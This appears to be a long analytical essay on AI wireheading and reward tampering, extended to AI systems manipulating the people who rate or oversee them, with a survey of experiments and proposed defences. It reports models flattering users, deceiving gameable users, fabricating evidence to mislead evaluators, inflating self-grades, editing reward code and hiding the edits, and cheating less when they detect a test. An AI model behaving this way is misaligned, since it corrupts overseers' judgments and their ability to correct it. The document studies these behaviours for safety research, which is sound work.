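It also matters whose wishes count. The government also relies on the button to find out whether the AI is safe. From its point of view, the AI has corrupted a measurement and the owners are accomplices. Talking about "the designers" is convenient when one group builds the reward channel and nobody else depends on it. With a chatbot, the developer, the business that deploys it and the user who rates its answers may each want the rating to measure something different.

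### Narrow measurement channels

Later in 2019, Armstrong's *Defining AI wireheading* proposed a definition that doesn't require the designers to specify every condition in advance. Under this definition, an agent wireheads if, instead of moving towards a goal, it manipulates a narrow channel that people intended to measure the goal, and the channel no longer measures the goal afterwards. A channel is narrow if it is much smaller than the thing it measures.

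Armstrong tests the definition on an AI whose task is to increase air pressure. It might:

- rewrite its internal reward counter
- modify the wire that leads into the counter
- threaten the humans who decide what to put on the wire
- take control of all the world's barometers and set them to record high pressure
- build a small dome around each barometer and pump in extra air
- fill the atmosphere with carbon dioxide to raise the pressure.

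He considers every case except the carbon dioxide one to be clear wireheading. Filling the atmosphere with carbon dioxide is a terrible way to give people better weather, but it changes the atmosphere itself, on the same scale as the goal.

Armstrong lists the humans between the wire and the barometers and treats them no differently. Their statements are a narrow channel that no longer measures the air pressure after the threat. This gives some support to the continuity argument from a writer who began with examples and then looked for a definition to fit them. The support is limited because a threat is an easy case and the list includes no flattery or gradual persuasion.

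The definition also separates two cases that the 2018 report treated as counterparts, the robot that holds its owner's records hostage and the boat that circles to hit the same targets. The robot's behavior resembles the threat in Armstrong's list. Armstrong thinks the boat probably isn't wireheading, because going round and hitting targets is what the agent was supposed to do in that game. He would be more inclined to call a similar trick wireheading in a city-building game such as SimCity, where the score is supposed to reflect many different activities.

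Narrowness is a matter of degree. If the domes around the barometers grow and merge until a single dome covers the planet, the AI really has increased the air pressure, so at some point it stopped wireheading. One commenter objected that hardly any simple goal would lead an AI to build medium-sized domes. If so, borderline domes may be rare in practice, but the definition still has no exact cutoff.

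Size is sometimes a poor guide when the channel consists of people. A robot that has talked an inspector into accepting cracked parts could go on to persuade the whole factory and then the whole town, but the parts would still be cracked. A robot that composes songs for a town to enjoy has manipulated a narrow channel if it flatters the local critic. If it slowly gives everyone in town a taste for its songs, the result is more like the dome over the planet, because people really do enjoy the music. It may still be unclear whether the robot has done its job or spoiled everyone's taste, and the number of people affected doesn't settle the question.

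Armstrong's discussion of schools raises a similar problem. He says that teaching to the test typically isn't wireheading, because teachers would drill students in skills and have them memorise facts anyway. This seems right, but it depends on an idea of what teachers normally and properly do, which the definition doesn't supply.

Commenting on *Defining AI wireheading*, the researcher Rohin Shah doubted that wireheading was a very useful category. He thought it was a fuzzy subset of specification gaming, and probably not the only subset that could lead to catastrophe. He would be surprised if anyone found a solution to all wireheading that didn't also solve specification gaming. But he allowed that particular kinds of wireheading with clear distinguishing features, such as reward tampering, could have their own solutions.

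Shah's exception may not extend to tampering with people. When an agent edits its reward code, engineers can find the unauthorised change by comparing the file with an earlier copy. But an overseer's opinions change for many reasons, and comparing them with earlier ones doesn't show which changes were legitimate.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Armstrong's definition takes the goal as given. But if a person's wishes set the goal and the AI can change those wishes, it is unclear which goal to use. In their 2024 paper on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues introduced a model for such cases called a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, which adds the person's cognitive state, θ, to the standard model. The AI's actions can change both θ and the outside world, so the transition function gives the probability of each new combination of the two. Each cognitive state has its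 own reward function, R_θ, which gives the value that a person in that state would put on any action, including actions the AI takes while they are in a different state.

In the main example, Bob is in either a natural state or an influenced one. At each step, the AI can show him conspiracy content, which puts him in the influenced state, or do nothing, which returns him to the natural state. He evaluates these actions as follows:

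| Bob's cognitive state when he evaluates | Showing conspiracy content | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | −100 | 10 |
| Influenced | 100 | −100 |

Natural Bob doesn't want the AI to show him conspiracy content, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist. Influenced Bob wants the AI to keep showing it, even if he were to stop being one. The best policy is never to show the content by Natural Bob's standard, and always to show it by Influenced Bob's. Carroll and colleagues call such a situation "normatively ambiguous", meaning that no policy is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach.

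One possible compromise is to evaluate each step by the standard Bob holds at that step. Over two steps, showing the content earns −100 + 100 = 0, while doing nothing earns 20. Over three steps, showing the content earns 100 and doing nothing earns only 30. So an AI that expects to interact with Bob for three or more steps does best by this measure if it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, which most people would probably find objectionable.

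Carroll and colleagues argue that, even if the numbers are right, this answer depends on two disputed assumptions: that we can add up a person's evaluations over time, and that one Bob's points are worth the same as the other's. If natural Bob knew how the AI would use his ratings, he could lower his rating of the content from −100 to −1,000, and doing nothing would again be best over three steps. Influenced Bob could then reverse the result by raising his own rating from 100 to 1,000, and neither would have a reason to stop escalating.

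Using Bob's initial standard throughout gives a more appealing answer, but only because he started in the natural state. If he had already been a conspiracy theorist when he met the AI, the AI would have to influence him again whenever he lost interest. The initial standard also does not always discourage influence. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he became one. An AI that served his initial ambition would push him to become a poet and to remain one.

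The ambiguity disappears once the designers decide how to combine the different standards. Carroll and colleagues prove that any such decision turns the problem into an ordinary Markov decision process with the same best policies. The proof stores the entire history in the state and gives one reward at the end, equal to the value the chosen standard assigns to that history. This construction works for any standard, but the designers have to choose one before they can use it.

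### The same numbers in another story

Carroll and colleagues argue that no general rule can derive the right standard from the numbers, using a different story about the same model. Diana is tired and on the couch, scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which makes her energetic, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. When tired, Diana rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. When energetic, she rates a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, and she applies these ratings even to times when she is tired and doesn't want a nudge.

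Every number and transition is the same as in Bob's case. Yet many people who think the AI should leave Bob alone will think the trainer should nudge Diana. If they are right about both, no rule based only on the mathematical structure can be correct, because any such rule would give the same result in both cases.

Carroll and colleagues adopt these two verdicts only for the sake of argument, and acknowledge that nudging Diana could be paternalistic. Someone who thinks the trainer should respect her wishes will see no conflict between the cases. But the argument still works if the influence is acceptable in just one story with these numbers, and there are many candidates in education. For example, a child who hates piano practice may later be very glad that a teacher insisted on it.

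A better objection is that the model leaves out the facts that explain our different reactions, namely that conspiracy theories are usually false and exercise is usually healthy. With these facts included, the two cases would no longer be identical. Carroll and colleagues agree that their description is incomplete but doubt that anyone could include everything relevant in practice.

Even with a complete description, we would need a rule about which facts matter. For example, we could evaluate the AI's actions by what Bob would want if his beliefs were accurate. This would probably settle his case, because false beliefs changed him. But Diana may know the same facts about exercise whether she is on the couch or at the gym, so we couldn't use this rule to decide which Diana to listen to.

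Carroll and colleagues also propose a rule that avoids choosing between a person's different standards. The AI may follow a policy only if the person, in every cognitive state they could reach, would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. With the numbers above, the AI would never show Bob conspiracy content, but the trainer would never nudge Diana either. A piano teacher who followed the same rule would have to let the child skip practice. In these cases, the rule has the same effect as choosing the standard that favours inaction.

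### Teaching and manipulating an overseer

The same problem arises when an AI changes an overseer's standards. A robot might try to get its inspector to accept hairline cracks. It could show the inspector the results of strength tests, answer their objections and leave the decision to them. Or it could bring up the subject at the end of every long shift until they gave in. Nearly everyone would call the first teaching and the second manipulation, even if the inspector ended up with the same opinion and gave the robot the same reward.

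The designers' intentions don't explain this difference, because the long-shift method would still be manipulation if they had wanted the robot to wear the inspector down. If a definition of tampering based on those intentions counts any approval by the designers, then manipulating an overseer isn't tampering when they approve of it. If it counts only legitimate approval, it needs a standard of legitimacy that the designers' intentions can't supply.

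Kanwal and Tran propose that designers should regulate how an AI affects the development of people's preferences. They want people's values to remain coherent, to be endorsed on reflection by the people who hold them, to rest on good evidence and to be safe from manipulation. They point out that institutions openly shape what people want, for example through moral education and public health campaigns against smoking. Their proposal gives designers a broader target than a user's current preferences. But it is itself a set of norms about how people may be influenced, and requiring designers to prevent manipulation doesn't define what manipulation is.

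There may therefore be a line between teaching an overseer and manipulating one, and designers may be able to draw it well enough for practical purposes. The line would come from a norm about how one may change another person's mind. That norm might well treat people differently from devices, for instance by allowing an AI to argue with its overseer but never to edit its own reward code. The difference would come from the norm itself, and the designers' intentions would only reflect it.

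Engineers can set the permitted range of a gauge however they like, but a human overseer can also object to an influence that the designers approved, or agree in advance to one that would otherwise be unacceptable. If Diana hired the trainer last week and told it to ignore her complaints, a nudge on the couch is a service she asked for. If the maker of her phone switched the nudges on without telling her, to sell gym memberships, she never agreed to them, although the same table of numbers fits both cases.

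## Evidence from systems trained on human approval

A norm about how an AI may change a person's mind affects training only if someone builds it into the reward. Otherwise, training should favour whatever raises approval, whether the AI does better work or makes the judge more lenient. Several research groups have tested this, and most of their results show that training on approval rewards flattery and deception.

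That alone doesn't show that influencing people is connected to altering code, since a chatbot might learn to flatter its users without becoming more likely to edit its reward function. To show a connection, researchers have to train a system on one behavior and test it for the other, as Anthropic did in 2024.

### What users reward

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings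 probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

A hypothetical example shows how changing the weights can favor flattery. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings make up 10% of the reward, the frank answer scores 0.77 and the flattering one 0.63. At 40%, the frank answer scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72. The flattering answer scores higher once the ratings make up more than a third of the reward, even though the ratings themselves haven't changed.

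Before the launch, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the launch checks measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update because of the users' response. If the people who try out a model have the same weakness for flattery as the people whose ratings trained it, they will approve of the flattery too.

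OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. But the update also changed how the model used memory and recent information, so OpenAI's account can't isolate the effect of users' ratings. The episode is good evidence that real users reward flattery, but it provides no evidence about whether the model was aiming at their ratings or would have altered code to get them.

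Williams and colleagues studied ratings alone. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, and used language models to play the users, so no person supplied any reward. Besides the setting in which users consider smoking, they built one in which the chatbot's booking tool fails. The user can't see the failure and tends to give a bad rating when told about it. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was claiming to have made the booking or asking whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather.

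In a third setting, users wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as stealing or taking drugs. A chatbot would predictably learn to give bad advice if every user rewarded it, so Williams and colleagues made most users sensible and left a few "gameable", meaning that harmful behaviour could win their approval. Even when only 2% were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

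This happens because the chatbot gets more reward if it can tell the two groups apart. Suppose 98% of users give 1 for good advice and 0 for encouragement, and the other 2% do the reverse. Giving everyone good advice earns 0.98 on average, giving everyone encouragement earns 0.02, and giving each group what it prefers earns 1. Evans and Kasirzadeh's simulated recommender had to spend part of each episode identifying its user, but here the chatbot could tell the groups apart from the user's background, even when the researchers didn't describe anyone as gullible.

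This sort of targeting is hard to find by sampling. If 2% of users are gameable, an auditor who reads 20 randomly chosen conversations has a 67% chance of seeing no gameable user. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also missed the targeting, since the trained model's scores with 2% gameable users were no different from the original model's.

The researchers chose the simulated users' weaknesses, so the experiment can't show how common those weaknesses are among real users. The chatbot made no one more gullible and mostly exploited weaknesses users already had, which is closer to reward gaming than to reward tampering. The exception is the smoking setting, where the chatbot's advice changed the mood in which users rated its later messages.

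### Convincing an evaluator

Paid evaluators are harder to target, because a model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. It can still exploit weaknesses that most evaluators share. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

Wen and colleagues trained small language models on two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Its reward came from a reward model that imitated human judgments, either of answers like these or of chatbot replies in general. In the second, a model wrote programs and received a reward if the program passed two very simple tests. They then paid 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs, with bonuses for correct verdicts. The judges had three minutes for each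 answer and ten for each program.

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but it made their work considerably more convincing:

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialised reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
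| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

In the worst case, people choosing between two answers did worse than chance. The trained models invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read, so the students relied on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so lack of effort doesn't explain their mistakes. Models trained on true correctness misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused this.

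These models exploited evaluators' short deadlines and common shortcuts, and sometimes falsified the evidence, but none changed an evaluator's standards. Falsifying the evidence would be input tampering in the broad sense, which includes altering what an overseer sees.

The programming result is relevant to continuity because it resembles the earlier test in which a factory replaces its inspector with a camera and the same lamp fools both. Here a program supplied all the reward, and what the model learned from it later fooled people. Wen and colleagues had designed the program to imitate human judges, and its verdicts matched the judges' almost as closely as the judges' matched each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). A person and a program can evidently have the same weakness and serve the same function in the reward channel. The experiment didn't test whether a model that exploits this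 weakness is also more likely to alter code.

One could also reward a model directly for changing somebody's mind. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained two small models to act as prosecutors in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A larger language model played the juror and reported how likely it was to convict after each of three exchanges. The prosecutor's reward was

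r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1f,

where μ₀ and μ₃ are the juror's initial and final probabilities of conviction, and f is a score for correct formatting. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could count the claims that the prosecutor made up. The language model that played the juror also did the counting.

Training raised the smaller model's average effect on a sceptical juror, who began at 0.1, from 0.49 to 0.86. Made-up claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The prosecutors also distorted real evidence more often and put more pressure on the juror to change its belief. They also made up more claims when selling houses and giving nutritional advice, although they had not been trained on either task.

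Honest methods could also earn reward. In 8,800 simulated trials based on 100 of the cases, Wei and colleagues found that logical argument was associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, as were fabrication and pressure. The reward therefore gave the models no reason to prefer evidence to fabrication. This fits Everitt and Hutter's point that a sum of rewards contains no record of how the agent earned them.

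It is debatable whether the prosecutors corrupted their reward. If the designers wanted only a more convinced juror, the observed reward was accurate, as it would be for a platform that wants only clicks. Wei and colleagues had a stricter standard, which they built into the reward in a further experiment by subtracting 0.3 for each forbidden tactic. A prosecutor who moved the juror from 0.1 to 0.96 would earn 0.86 for the change but lose 0.9 for using three forbidden tactics. The penalty cut the use of these tactics by more than half, but it also made the prosecutors considerably less persuasive. Because the juror was a program throughout, the study shows how training responds to a reward for changing beliefs, but not how people would have reacted.

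### Plans and habits

The behaviour in these studies could come from a plan to influence the judge or from habits that training happened to strengthen. One way to tell would be to guarantee the outcome and check whether the behaviour continued, as in the definition of intention discussed earlier. The studies examined less direct evidence.

Williams and colleagues had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before replying to the same user, described once as dependent on the chatbot and once as independent. The reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often proposed deceiving the user for their own benefit. Openly harmful motives were rare. If the written reasoning reflects how the chatbot chose its replies, the chatbot had something like a paternalistic plan. But written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, and Williams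 and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about intent. The chatbot's targeting of dependent users doesn't establish intent either, since encouraging users who seem dependent could be a habit rather than a plan.

In their booking experiment, the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of booking instead. Because the researchers changed the data before training the model, this switch may have come from the training process and not from a plan in the model to reach its goal another way. A better test would block the lie after training and see whether the chatbot found the other method by itself.

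Wei and colleagues tested whether their prosecutor models could recognise their own fabricated claims by showing them the claims and asking whether each was true according to the record. The models got worse at this as training went on, and they made more mistakes during a trial than outside one. Some of the false claims were therefore probably errors rather than lies.

After extra training, the prosecutors could identify fabrications almost perfectly, but they used forbidden tactics about as often as before. In another version, the researchers listed the forbidden tactics in the instructions, and the models' reasoning showed that they knew the rules they were breaking. This may be closer to recklessness than to a plan, since a model can have the information it needs to avoid a false claim and not use it when choosing what to say.

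Wen and colleagues tried to detect the deception inside the model. They trained a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, using a method that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. On their own model, the probe did little better than guessing. The model may not have represented its wrong programs as deceptive, or it may have done so in a form the probe couldn't read.

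### A model that grades itself

If training strengthens whatever raises the score, something similar should happen even without a judge to persuade. Africa and Ting tested this in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* by having two small models do a task and then grade their own work from 0 to 1. In one condition, the grade was the reward. In another, the models still graded themselves, but the reward came from an outside measure of accuracy. In a control condition, they gave no grades.

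The effect was largest when the models wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles. When its own grade was the reward, Llama-3.1-8B soon gave itself about 0.95, while its accuracy was about 0.05. When the reward was an outside score instead, its accuracy was about 0.20. The self-awarded grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.55 even when they didn't affect the reward, and by about 0.92 when they did, so control over the reward explains roughly 0.37 of the gap. The inflation was only about 0.20 for classifying film reviews as positive or negative, where the right answer is clearer.

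A short proof explains the direction of the result. Suppose honest work earns at most r per step, where r is less than 1, and manipulation is always available and always earns 1. Then manipulating now is better than working honestly now by at least 1 − r, however much the agent values later rewards.

Africa and Ting's models were in a similar position to a robot that can press its own reward button. The result supports the first premise of the continuity argument, at least as a description of what training strengthens, because reward had a similar effect even when there was nobody to flatter. But a simple habit of writing high numbers would also explain the result. One model kept its accuracy on arithmetic at about 75% while it inflated its grades, so a model can cheat and still do the work. None of the models was trained with one kind of judge and then tested with another, so the experiment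 can't show that flattery leads to interference with code.

### From flattery to reward code

Anthropic's researchers looked for that connection in the experiment mentioned earlier, in which a model edited its reward code in 45 of 32,768 trials. The first task rewarded the model for echoing a user's political views. A later one rewarded it for altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. The researchers designed these tasks to reward cheating, so the model didn't have to win over a real user. Without further training, models that had learned to flatter sometimes went on to alter the checklist, and models that had learned to alter the checklist sometimes went on to rewrite the reward code. In seven trials the model also edited a file to hide what it had done.

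These numbers are small but unlikely to be due to chance. The model trained only to be helpful never tampered in its 100,000 trials, whereas at the same rate it would have done so about 137 times.

Another result is stronger evidence for continuity. Training the model to stop flattering people made it tamper with its reward much less often, though still more than a model that had never been through the series. General harmlessness training made no significant difference. Changing how the model treated users therefore also changed how it treated code, as one would expect if both behaviours came partly from one tendency. That tendency may have been very broad, such as doing whatever seems likely to be rewarded in a training exercise, and need not have involved any idea of a person as part of the reward channel.

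Critics who read the transcripts objected that some of the edits were benign. The user had asked only how many rounds of training the model had been through. The reward file returned −10 whatever the model did, and in some trials the model took this for a fault, edited the file and told the user. In one trial it raised the reward to −9 to show progress. In one of the much worse cases, the model deleted the file that checked for tampering, remarked that it had been in the way, and set its reward to a million. One of the experimenters replied that a model asked for a number should not edit its reward function, however good its motives, but agreed that the paper should have discussed the benign-looking cases.

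Repairing a faulty reward is like wiping dust off a camera, so benign edits shouldn't count as evidence that flattery leads to tampering. But even if only a quarter of the 45 edits were objectionable, at that rate the model trained only to be helpful would have made about 34 such edits. The connection still holds, although it is weaker than the published count suggests.

The critics' second complaint is harder to answer. The researchers had told the model that a separate preference model determined its reward, but the file it edited didn't use one, so that file could hardly have been its real reward function. The model is confused in many of the transcripts, which makes it difficult to know what it thought it was doing. Anthropic made no claim about how models then in use would behave in realistic situations.

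Most evidence about newer models comes from safety tests that don't first train the model to flatter. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card (a published safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview, describes two cases in which the model hacked a scoring system so that it always returned perfect scores. In a third case, the model had a nearly perfect answer that it had obviously obtained by cheating, but it submitted a less suspicious one and mentioned avoiding detection in its reasoning. The model targeted a program in the first two cases and what an evaluator would believe in the third, but the summary gives no reason to think that one behavior led to the other.

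In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) describes a similar mixture in tests that tempt models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 seemed so honest that when automatic graders marked some of its solutions as cheating, peralice suspected bugs in the graders. On closer inspection, the graders were right. The model had described its solutions as using slightly different numbers from the ones in its code. Peralice, reading the description, had almost overruled a program that was checking the code.

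In one test, peralice added a line telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring its behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. A fixed habit would not have changed so much. Fable 5.2 may have cheated less because it believed it was being observed, but the added line may also have suggested that cheating was unwelcome. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

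Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports markedly less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more responses that are too discouraging. The model was also significantly more likely than earlier ones to say that it was being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, LessWrong, 2026) quotes a related figure for the later Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, signs inside the model indicated that it treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

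As cheema points out, Anthropic says little about how this awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. A low flattery score may therefore mean that a model flatters less in general, or only when it notices a test. If developers reward models for doing well on such tests, the evaluators are overseers too, and a model that behaves better only for them has raised its reward by misleading them.

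### How far people can be moved

How much this matters for human overseers depends partly on how easily an AI can change their minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. They instructed the systems to persuade and didn't train them on the participants' reactions, so the results concern AI's ability to persuade rather than the effects of training on approval.

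Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. The AI systems shifted these ratings 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did and 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics and researched them beforehand. In a separate experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to an AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking to a canvasser.

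The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a system to human speed and message length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than coached debaters. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people were very poor at noticing when their partner was making things up. An overseer with three minutes to judge a long answer is likely to have the same difficulty.

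Most of the effect wore off. Five to ten months later, the shift in people's attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* that covert persuasion had much less effect than open persuasion. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, and the third used only the ordinary chatbot. The covert arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36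 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 points.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger chatbots pose to democracy, because a chatbot can't force people into a conversation meant to persuade them. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) also argues that the large effects found in studies have not carried over to the real world.

An AI can reach overseers more easily than voters. An overseer's job is to read what the AI produces, so the AI doesn't have to wait for the right subject to come up. The effect also doesn't have to last, because an overseer's approval of a bad answer can go into the training data, where it will stay even if they change their mind the next day.

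Gradually lowering an overseer's standards would require a more durable effect, and the eight-week result is mildly reassuring about that. But people may hold their political opinions more firmly than their idea of an acceptable crack in a machine part, and neither experiment asked anyone to judge the AI's work.

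## Which defences still work when the sensor is a person

Designers don't need to know how much an AI could influence its overseers if they can build one that gains nothing by manipulating them. Researchers have proposed several ways to remove the incentive to tamper with a reward function, which provide a practical test of the continuity argument. If manipulating an overseer is the same kind of act as interfering with a device, a remedy that works for the device should also work for the person, perhaps with some adjustment.

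### Securing the signal

The simplest remedy is to put the equipment out of the agent's reach. As *REALab* points out, robotics researchers often keep the machines that calculate rewards physically apart from the robot's work area. Encryption similarly protects the signal itself.

Neither the fingerprint lock nor the encrypted channel protects the judge. The robot that took its owner's records hostage left both intact. Isolation has a further problem when the judge is a person, because overseers have to look at the work, and the agent can flatter or mislead them through whatever shows it to them. *REALab* notes that tampering is easier to avoid when the task is to move objects than when the agent has to talk to its supervisor.

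Designers can also collect all the judgments before the agent acts, which protects human judgments and sensor readings equally well. But *REALab* expects real systems to alternate between collecting data, learning and acting. Each new round of judgments then comes from people whom the previous version of the system may have influenced.

Everitt and Hutter don't expect isolation or encryption to hold indefinitely, since a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. They look instead for designs in which tampering is not an instrumental goal.

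### Scoring the future by today's standards

An ordinary agent scores each future outcome with whatever reward function will be in force at the time, so a plan that includes rewriting the function can score very well. In current-reward-function optimization, the agent scores all future outcomes with the function it has now. If Sₜ is the state at time t and Θₜ the reward function in use at that time, an ordinary agent at time k maximises

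R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + …,

while the modified agent maximises

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + ….

Suppose a robot has time to make 100 parts, and its inspector passes 70% of them. It could instead spend a tenth of that time wearing the inspector down, after which it would make 90 parts and the inspector would pass 90% of them. An ordinary agent prefers this because it expects 81 approvals instead of 70. But only 63 of those parts would meet the inspector's present standards, so an agent that uses those standards has no reason to wear the inspector down.

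The designers still have to decide what the agent assumes about its own future. If somebody changes its reward function, it will start pursuing a different goal. An agent that takes this into account when it plans has a reason to preserve its present function, so that its later actions still serve its present goal. In the rocks-and-diamonds game, where the initial function wrongly rewards rocks, this agent collects rocks and avoids the user who would correct the function.

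The other version plans as if it would always use today's function, even though it won't. It has no reason to avoid the user or alter the function, so it accepts the correction and collects diamonds. Everitt and Hutter think the choice between the two versions depends on whether designers care more about protecting the function from accidents or about being able to change it.

The first version looks dangerous when the overseer is human. If an inspector accepts hairline cracks, a robot acting to preserve that standard has a reason to keep the inspector away from a training course that might change it. Everitt and Hutter warned in their 2018 report that such an agent could stop its reward function from learning by incapacitating the people who provide the feedback.

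The second version transfers better, but the agent needs a copy of the overseer's present standards. Engineers can copy a program's reward function exactly, but for a person they have to build a model of how the person judges and then freeze it. Evans and Kasirzadeh point out that nobody knows how to make such a model detailed enough, or how to let it change as the person's interests would have changed anyway. With a frozen model, someone who became interested in politics on their own would keep getting the articles they liked before.

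Carroll and colleagues describe a more serious case, in which a therapy chatbot learns what its user, Charlie, values while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may then encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Retraining the model periodically may not help, because the chatbot may already have entrenched the views that the new model will learn.

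A frozen program can be out of date too. The 2018 report describes an agent that works out that people object to stealing before its reward function reflects this. If it uses only the current function, it steals. The designers can fix the function as soon as they notice, and nobody will wonder whether the fix reflects what they really want. When they update a model of a person, they also have to ask whether the AI caused the person to change.

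### Learning what the overseer wants

Another approach makes the intended reward the agent's goal and treats feedback only as evidence about that reward. Everitt and Hutter call this direct learning. An agent that learns this way gains nothing from approval it obtained by flattery, provided it treats such approval as less informative.

For example, suppose a robot thinks there is a 50% chance that hairline cracks are acceptable. An inspector who has heard no flattery approves a cracked part 90% of the time if such cracks are acceptable and 10% of the time if they aren't. Approval then raises the robot's estimate to

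0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

If a flattered inspector approves 90% of cracked parts in either case, approval leaves the robot's estimate at 0.5, so the robot learns nothing by flattering the inspector.

But if the robot's model of the inspector leaves out flattery, the robot will also raise its estimate to 0.9 when the inspector approves after being flattered. It has no reason to flatter on purpose, because its model predicts that flattery has no effect, but it will draw the wrong conclusion whenever its ordinary conversation happens to be flattering.

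The designers have to write this part of the model themselves, because the agent never observes the intended reward and so its data can't show how often a flattered approval is mistaken. Everitt and Hutter point out that feedback the agent has tampered with doesn't fit the common assumption that people usually choose what serves their goals, with some random errors. Engineers can measure how glare affects a camera by photographing objects they already know, and they could test an inspector in much the same way on parts with known cracks, but they have no known answers to check against for what a person values.

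Even with a good model, the agent has a reason to seek more informative feedback, and it might interrogate people against their will to get it. It could also wrongly dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

Counterfactual learning doesn't require designers to describe tampered feedback. The agent works out what reward function its overseer would have taught it if it had followed a fixed, safe policy, and then maximises that function. In the grid game, the safe policy might be to go to the user and stay there. In the factory, it might be to make parts without speaking to the inspector. Designers could estimate what the inspector would have taught by studying inspectors who work with silent robots.

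The method requires that feedback arise in the same way in the real and the imagined case. It protects overseers from manipulation, but it also discards what they learn from the AI. Suppose a robot showed its inspector sound test results and the inspector began to accept hairline cracks. The robot would ignore the new standard, because in the imagined case it stays silent and the inspector never sees the results. It would ignore the new standard of an inspector it had worn down for the same reason.

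### Choosing whom to ask

An agent can bias what it learns without changing anyone's mind. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. Achieving the goal brings a reward of 10 if it is to become a banker and 1 if it is to become a doctor.

If a child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a goal by choosing which parent to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of process "riggable", because the agent's policy affects the reward function it should expect to learn. Nobody has deceived either parent, and both answer sincerely.

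Rigging can make an agent act against every goal it might adopt. Suppose the child loses 2 points by visiting the mother. The child still goes, because 10 − 2 is more than 1. But the visit lowers the score under either goal, from 10 to 8 for someone who wanted to be a banker and from 1 to −1 for someone who wanted to be a doctor.

At the other extreme, suppose the parents always agree, and the child doesn't know which career they favour. Asking either one then reveals a fact that the child can't affect. This process is "uninfluenceable", and so are direct and counterfactual learning.

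A process can also fall between these, if the agent can influence it but can't push it in a chosen direction on average. For example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent normally gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it gets one if the other side wins. Either way, there is a 50% chance that the reward will be for a white win, which makes the process "unriggable". But the agent should still swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

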